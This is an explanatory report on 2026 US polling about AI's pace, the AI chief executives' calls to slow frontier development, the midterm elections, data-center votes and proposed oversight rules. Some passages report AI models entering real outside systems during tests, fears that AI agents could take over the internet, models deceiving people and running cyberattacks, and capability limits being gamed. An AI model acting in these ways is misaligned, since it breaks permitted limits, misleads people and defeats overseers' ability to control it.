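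Wording and question order might add to the difference. HarrisX also asked whether AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks (72% agreed) and whether it was the start of a new industrial revolution (71%). If those questions came first, they would have made people feel better about AI, but HarrisX's summary doesn't give the question order or the exact wording of the favorability question. It doesn't name a sponsor either, so readers can't judge whether a client had an interest in the result.

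A 13-point difference between methods is larger than any change Fox measured in its own AI questions between December and July. It therefore remains uncertain whether most voters like or dislike AI, and any citation of "54% unfavorable" should name the pollster. There is stronger evidence that voters want caution, since even Narrative Strategies' respondents, who mostly viewed AI favorably, preferred moving carefully to moving quickly.

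## September and October 2026: company leaders call for a slowdown and pollsters ask about pace again

In January, 59% of voters told Fox that the use of AI was moving too quickly. By September, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and President Trump was refusing to support a slowdown. Pollsters asked the public about pace again during that dispute.

### The July letter

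On July 28, employees of companies that build frontier models, the most advanced kind of AI, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

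The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated development means using AI to build the next AI. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the signatories weren't asking for one yet. OpenAI took a similar position, saying in a statement that it believed the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

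Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists different ideas that other executives published that week. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access to powerful AI would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had organized a letter in favor of open models, which anyone can download. Both ideas are hard to combine with a slowdown, because the pace of AI is easier to control when only a few companies have the most powerful models.

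### The September calls and Trump's reply

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the letter and called on companies to start slowing down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He was also alarmed that AI companies' models had entered real outside systems during tests, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

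Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps would not halt the training of new models, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

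Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed with him the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to admitting outside evaluators and that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

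Trump rejected the idea the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also quotes him as saying that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". But he conceded that "we could put guardrails".

### The case for slowing down and the case against

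Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could let companies greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when prominent technologists first called for one, because the models were too weak to show the behavior that worries him. He compares studying the risks of those models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how such behavior arises and how to prevent it.

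Amodei wants companies to slow down together so that none of them gives up a commercial advantage by being careful. Competitors who agree to limit their own progress may be breaking antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Altman acknowledged that safety measures have "significant costs" but wrote on X, in a post quoted by ABC News, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

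Trump made two arguments against slowing down. The first is that if the feared harms won't happen, a slowdown has drawbacks and no benefit. The second is that if whoever wins the AI race gains a decisive advantage, the United States might be right to keep going even if some of the harms are real, because losing to China could be worse.

Amodei responds to the second argument by saying that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That depends on how long the lead is. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies didn't, a lead of less than a year would disappear. In July, Amodei had called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques (training a model on the output of a stronger one) that help China, which might lengthen the lead. An agreement with China would remove the problem, but Amodei concedes that compliance would be hard to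 verify. People who agree with him about the dangers can therefore still disagree about whether slowing down is wise.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection. He agrees that an unrestrained race between companies is likely to end badly, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits negotiated among the leading companies could also protect them from newer competitors. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, since he wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he followed it with proposals for legislation. But voters were skeptical of both the federal government and the industry as regulators.

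### What voters and company leaders want to slow

The company leaders and the voters were mostly talking about different things, so the leaders' calls for a slowdown don't show that they had come around to the voters' view. The January pace question was about the *use* of AI. Amodei wants to slow the rate at which new models become more capable, and he says little in his plan about how quickly employers, schools and hospitals should adopt existing models.

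A slowdown in development could leave many voters' complaints unaddressed. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026) that his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks on the highway day and night. Even if AI companies spent another six months testing their next model, a trucking company could still automate his route with the technology it already had. In an NBC News poll (2026), 56% of adults thought a school that prohibits AI would prepare students better for the future than one that integrates it, but no frontier lab has offered to keep AI out of classrooms.

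Conversely, a government could restrict AI in schools and hiring, which might satisfy many voters, while companies kept training more powerful models as fast as they could. Those rules would not address Amodei's fear of losing control of such models.

Still, there is some overlap, because slower progress would eventually mean fewer new uses and many people worry about the same dangers as the experts. On September 30, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of adults were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, pointed out that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

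### The AP-NORC poll

The best evidence on pace from the autumn comes from a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24-28, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and published the AI results on October 8. The respondents belong to AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and answered online or by telephone.

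The pollsters asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right". Sixty-four percent said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast.

The topline from AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of ±2.9 points for the full sample, ±4.3 for Democrats and ±4.7 for Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party as members of it. The 22-point gap between the parties is much larger than sampling error would explain. The Republican majority is less certain, because the true figure could be as low as 49%. In YouGov's July poll, the parties were 12 points apart on pace. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have widened the gap, but the two polls differ in too many ways to show that it did.

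AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI.

| Goal | Adults who called it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | about 8 in 10 |
| Protecting US workers | about 8 in 10 |
| Minimizing environmental harm | most |
| Growing the US economy | most |
| Promoting technological innovation | about half |
| Competing with other countries such as China | slightly under half |

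Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted human control, innovation and protection for workers. Republicans were more likely to emphasize the economy and competition with China, and Democrats the environment.

The question didn't ask people to choose between goals, so they could have called every one extremely important. That makes it more telling that more than half didn't rate competition with China highly. For the same reason, the results can't show how many people would accept falling behind China in exchange for safer AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, probably would, since she objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

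Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 31% approved. Many of those who disapproved probably disapproved of him on most things, since 64% disapproved of his overall performance as president in NBC's poll, published before Amodei's essay. The AI figure is therefore not a good measure of opinion on his refusal to back a slowdown. Democrats hadn't gained much from the disapproval. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% thought neither could do a good job.

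### Does 64% mean opinion had shifted since January?

AP-NORC's 64% is 5 points higher than the 59% in the January poll. With Fox's stated margin of 3 points and AP-NORC's of 2.9, the margin of error for the gap is 4.2 points:

√(3.0² + 2.9²) = 4.2

AP-NORC's margin of error already includes the effect of weighting. The plain formula would give 2.1 points for 2,140 people, so the design effect is about 1.9, even larger than Annenberg's. Fox's margin probably doesn't include weighting. If Fox's design effect were like Annenberg's, the margin of error for the gap would be 4.9 points, so a 5-point gap is about the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce.

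Even if the gap is real, it may not reflect a change over time, because Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development.

It is harder to adjust for the difference between polling voters and polling adults. Going by the age pattern in the January poll, including unregistered people should have lowered AP-NORC's figure slightly. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI's development than people 60 and older, so including more young people would have raised the total. This reversal also supports the idea that young people distinguish between using AI and developing it.

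Pew and YouGov had both asked earlier in the year whether AI was "advancing" too quickly. Their questions are closer to AP-NORC's than Fox's is.

| Poll, 2026 | Subject | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, July | Advance | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
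| AP-NORC, September | Development | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The last three "too fast" figures are almost identical, although Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown by the time of the last one. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was lower in AP-NORC's poll (65%) than in Pew's (75%) or YouGov's (71%). That probably isn't a real decline. Almost nobody in AP-NORC's poll was recorded as unsure, and some undecided people probably chose the middle answer, as in the Fox poll.

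The four polls are strong evidence that a majority of Americans thought AI was moving too fast throughout 2026, whether the question was about use or development and whether or not respondents could easily answer that they were undecided. They don't show that the majority grew. To show that, the same pollster would have to ask the same question at two different times. Fox's summary of its September poll covers data centers but not pace or confidence in the government, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of either.

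There is better evidence of a change on other subjects. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, in polls by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute. If each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, as AP-NORC's smaller polls usually do, the margin for the change would be under 6 points, about half the 12-point rise. Much of the increase came from Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also describes growing worry. In its poll of September 18-21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People may have become more worried about AI without becoming more likely to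 say it was moving too fast, because most already thought so.

### Other polls that autumn

NBC News released its poll on September 6, six days before Amodei's essay. It surveyed more than 7,000 adults, and 70% said they were more worried than excited about AI, including 77% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. With a sample that large, question wording affects the results much more than sampling error does.

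In June, Pew had found 52% more concerned than excited, 18 points below NBC's figure. The gap may come from the answer choices rather than a rise in worry over the summer. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. NBC seems to have made people pick a side, since its figures for Trump's approval add up to exactly 100%. If Pew's 37% had split evenly, its result would have been 70.5%, almost the same as NBC's.

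In the NBC poll, 81% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg's summer figure was lower, at 68%, but Annenberg offered "about the right amount" as an answer, and a question without that option would tend to produce a higher figure. Either way, a large majority wanted more regulation before the chief executives asked for it.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published a poll on October 21 in which 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Ipsos interviewed members of its KnowledgePanel, who are recruited by random sampling, unlike the respondents in its January poll on government oversight. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) shows that 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

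The 42% falls within the 37% to 43% range Fox had found since 2023. The share saying "bad" was higher than the 47% in Fox's June 2025 poll, but about one in ten of Fox's respondents had given neither answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad. As in Fox's polls, people were more positive about AI's effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good for them personally and 49% bad.

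The ABC poll also helps to show how far the public shares the company leaders' fears.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Adults who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking, which features heavily in Amodei's essay, ranked first, and majorities of both parties considered it a high risk. Extinction ranked last, at one adult in three, which is still a large share for so extreme an outcome. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 73%, since people can be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely. Jobs, independence and inequality all ranked above extinction, and slower development wouldn't by itself settle how society deals with any of them.

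Younger people were the most negative about AI's effect on society. Sixty-five percent of those under 30 called it bad, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. Republicans were split, with 51% calling it good and 47% bad, while 63% of Democrats called it bad.

Fox published new results on September 22. Balara (2026), in *Voters question whether AI’s promise outweighs its risks*, reports that 71% of voters opposed AI data centers in their area, up from 67% in June, while 52% favored putting them in remote places. If Fox interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as it usually does, the margin of error for the change in local opposition is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

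In Fox's September poll, 71% of voters opposed a data center nearby and 52% favored one somewhere remote. Those figures add up to 123%, so if Fox asked everyone both questions, at least 23% of voters gave both answers. These voters, about a third of the local opponents, can't be against all data centers, and Fox names water supplies and energy bills as the main concerns. Opposition to a local data center is therefore poor evidence that a voter wants companies to stop building more powerful models.

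## November and December 2026: the midterm elections and the first government and company responses

Before the midterm elections of November 3, polls differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. In April, Balara reported for Fox that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would. In September, Axios reported that Republicans were slightly ahead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Later that month, Labow reported that an AP-NORC poll had Democrats 2 points ahead, but the largest group, 39% of adults, trusted neither party.

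### Neither party had a clear lead

Fox's 5-point Democratic lead looks bigger than the poll's 3-point margin of error, but that margin applies to a single share. A sample with too many people who prefer Democrats usually has too few who prefer Republicans, so the same error counts twice in the lead. For two answers to one question, the margin on the gap is:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With shares of 51% and 46% among 1,001 voters, the margin of error on the gap is ±6.1 points before accounting for weighting. The true figure could range from a Democratic lead of 11 points to a Republican lead of 1. Democrats were more likely ahead than behind, but Balara was right to say that neither party had a clear advantage. AP-NORC's 2-point gap has a margin of about 4 points, so it doesn't show a clear advantage either.

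The Fox result may also have little to do with AI. In January, Democrats led by 6 points in Fox's question about the race for Congress, almost the same as their lead on AI. In April, 84% of Republicans chose their own party on AI and 13% chose the Democrats. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll named a party, while AP-NORC let people choose neither. Many of Fox's respondents therefore probably just named the party they usually prefer.

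The issue of data centers may have helped Democrats more than AI in general did. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research survey in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The campaign group Climate Power publicized the result, and such groups tend to publicize favorable results.

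### How much AI mattered in the national races

Democrats won both houses of Congress easily. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. It calls AI a "newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties campaigned, mainly about lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against tech companies or data centers.

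Candidates can talk about an issue often without it deciding many votes. Pollsters got very different answers when they asked voters how much AI mattered.

| Poll | What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of any option |
| NBC News exit poll | How much of a factor AI and data centers were | 56% said crucial or major |

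The October figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave the second figure at a Newsweek event, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The exit poll result appears in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll for years, so this is probably the same finding reported twice.

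The type of question explains most of the difference. Voters could pick only one issue in the first two polls, but in the exit poll they could call any number of issues major. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices and also disliked a data center planned nearby would count toward the 56% but not toward the 1% or the 3%. In the March polls, too, most voters were very concerned about AI, but more were concerned about other things.

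Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that the low numbers understate the issue's importance. Nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, he writes, so even 3% is a large change. He also thinks anger about data centers adds to anger about prices, because people worry that data centers will raise their electricity bills. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning anyone could attribute the votes of people who named the cost of living to tariffs or rents.

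Britschgi acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which counts against his view. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such ads. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the ads hurt candidates, but it gives no evidence that they won seats.

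In exit polls, most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, and in Ohio's Senate race such voters supported the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who beat Senator Jon Husted (CBS News (2026)). But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so these results could appear even if the issue changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted mostly for Republicans. To measure the issue's effect, a pollster would have to find people who would otherwise have voted for the other party.

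The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The evidence favors Hashim, because Trump's low approval and the cost of living are enough to explain a Democratic win, and no published result identifies voters who switched parties over AI.

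AI may still have contributed to a broader discontent. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the Newsweek event that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. That sounds much like the complaint about pace in the January poll, though it is one adviser's impression.

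### Local votes on data centers

The local results were far more one-sided. On November 3, the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Reason counts two exceptions. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio.

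These contests don't represent the whole country, because data centers tend to reach the ballot where one is already in dispute. Still, the results are consistent with the national opposition Fox found in September. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek audience that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions.

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had also become more skeptical of data centers before the election, according to Mamo.

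The local votes could slow AI more than any policy aimed at its pace. Hashim cites Goldman Sachs, which warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. "Affect" might mean a few months' delay or a move to another county, so the reduction in computing power could be much smaller. Most people who voted for these restrictions were probably thinking about water and electricity, but some people in Buchanan's focus groups had a broader objection. When he explained that data centers support services such as Netflix and GPS, they replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more.

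### What campaign money achieved

Two rival networks of super PACs, both dependent on money from the AI industry, dominated AI campaign spending. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that preempts state rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants binding safety rules, and its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic.

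Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, including $44.4 million by groups favoring stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

| Groups | General-election results |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
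| Public First | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which target candidates they see as allies of the industry | All 11 of their targets lost |

In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim concludes that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. That may be true whatever caused the losses.

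But these results are weak evidence that voters rewarded support for AI safety. Public First supported candidates in both parties for the same purpose, and the Democrats it supported won while most of the Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. Leading the Future's three defeated candidates were all Republicans. The 11 targets were 10 people, because both groups opposed Husted. Nine of the 10 were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

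A primary is a better test because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second despite the larger sum spent for him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

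### The White House Accord

On September 29, five weeks before the election, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

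None of these steps limits how fast companies build AI or how fast schools and employers adopt it, so the accord does little for voters who think AI is moving too quickly.

The voluntary agreement does more about oversight. It can take effect much sooner than a law, and outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. But the companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, and they have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors can't check much at first. The audits' value will also depend on whether anyone outside the companies sees the results and whether bad results have consequences.

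The promises may still carry some legal weight. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that announced an audit and then ignored its findings could face awkward questions from all three.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. Democrats can start with hearings and subpoenas, which don't need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterward, how the Commerce Department approves chip exports to China, and whether the federal center that evaluates AI models is independent enough. Voters who doubted that the government could regulate AI properly would see closer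 scrutiny of both the companies and the regulators.

Passing new laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which by WilmerHale's count would mean winning over 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican House members. A major AI law therefore probably needs Trump's agreement.

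Hashim thinks Congress will pass a strong bill in the first months of 2027 that sets safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He expects it to go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely to sign, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they are preparing for a possible Democratic president. Hashim admits that Trump is unpredictable. A law on testing seems more likely than one on the pace of AI, because in September Trump rejected a slowdown but accepted the idea of guardrails.

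Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, writes that the election result upends Republican plans to override state AI laws. However, Hashim expects the new bill to include a narrower preemption of those laws.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) reads the election result as support for limits on AI and wants Democrats to act before 2028. Cygnal's poll partly supports her. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A crackdown would therefore be popular, but only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote.

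Democrats also disagree among themselves. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI, noting that many different kinds of Democrats won. Mamo opposes a national ban on data centers because some places need the investment. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, told the same Newsweek audience that he wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Persily replied that liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with a threat to human existence.

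### What the companies proposed

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turned his September call into proposals for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

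The waiting period would directly limit the pace of development, though not the use of existing models. The rest of the plan would strengthen oversight by giving new powers to the federal government, which most voters doubted could regulate AI properly. That doubt is a stronger reason to design the powers carefully than to leave them out, since most adults told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

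David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford tests and evaluators that a new competitor might not, and it spent heavily on the election to promote stronger rules. Leading the Future's backers also believe that regulation protects established companies.

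However, Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier labs, so most start-ups would be exempt. The government could also block Anthropic's own training, and it would be odd for a company to request that if it only wanted protection from rivals. The charge would be stronger against a law that let the leading companies write the tests or choose the evaluators. Penniman, by contrast, thinks some AI leaders publicly ask for rules while hoping the rules won't do much.

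On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that both men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Brockman's support is notable because he has donated to a network that campaigns for light regulation. The proposal is compatible with light regulation if companies set the limits by agreement, without government involvement, but most adults in Pew's February survey doubted that companies would act responsibly.

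Limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct word. If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

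Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number that companies could compare, provided they test on the same text and divide it into words in the same way. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warns that a limit on perplexity would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can become much better at writing software or breaking into computers this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.
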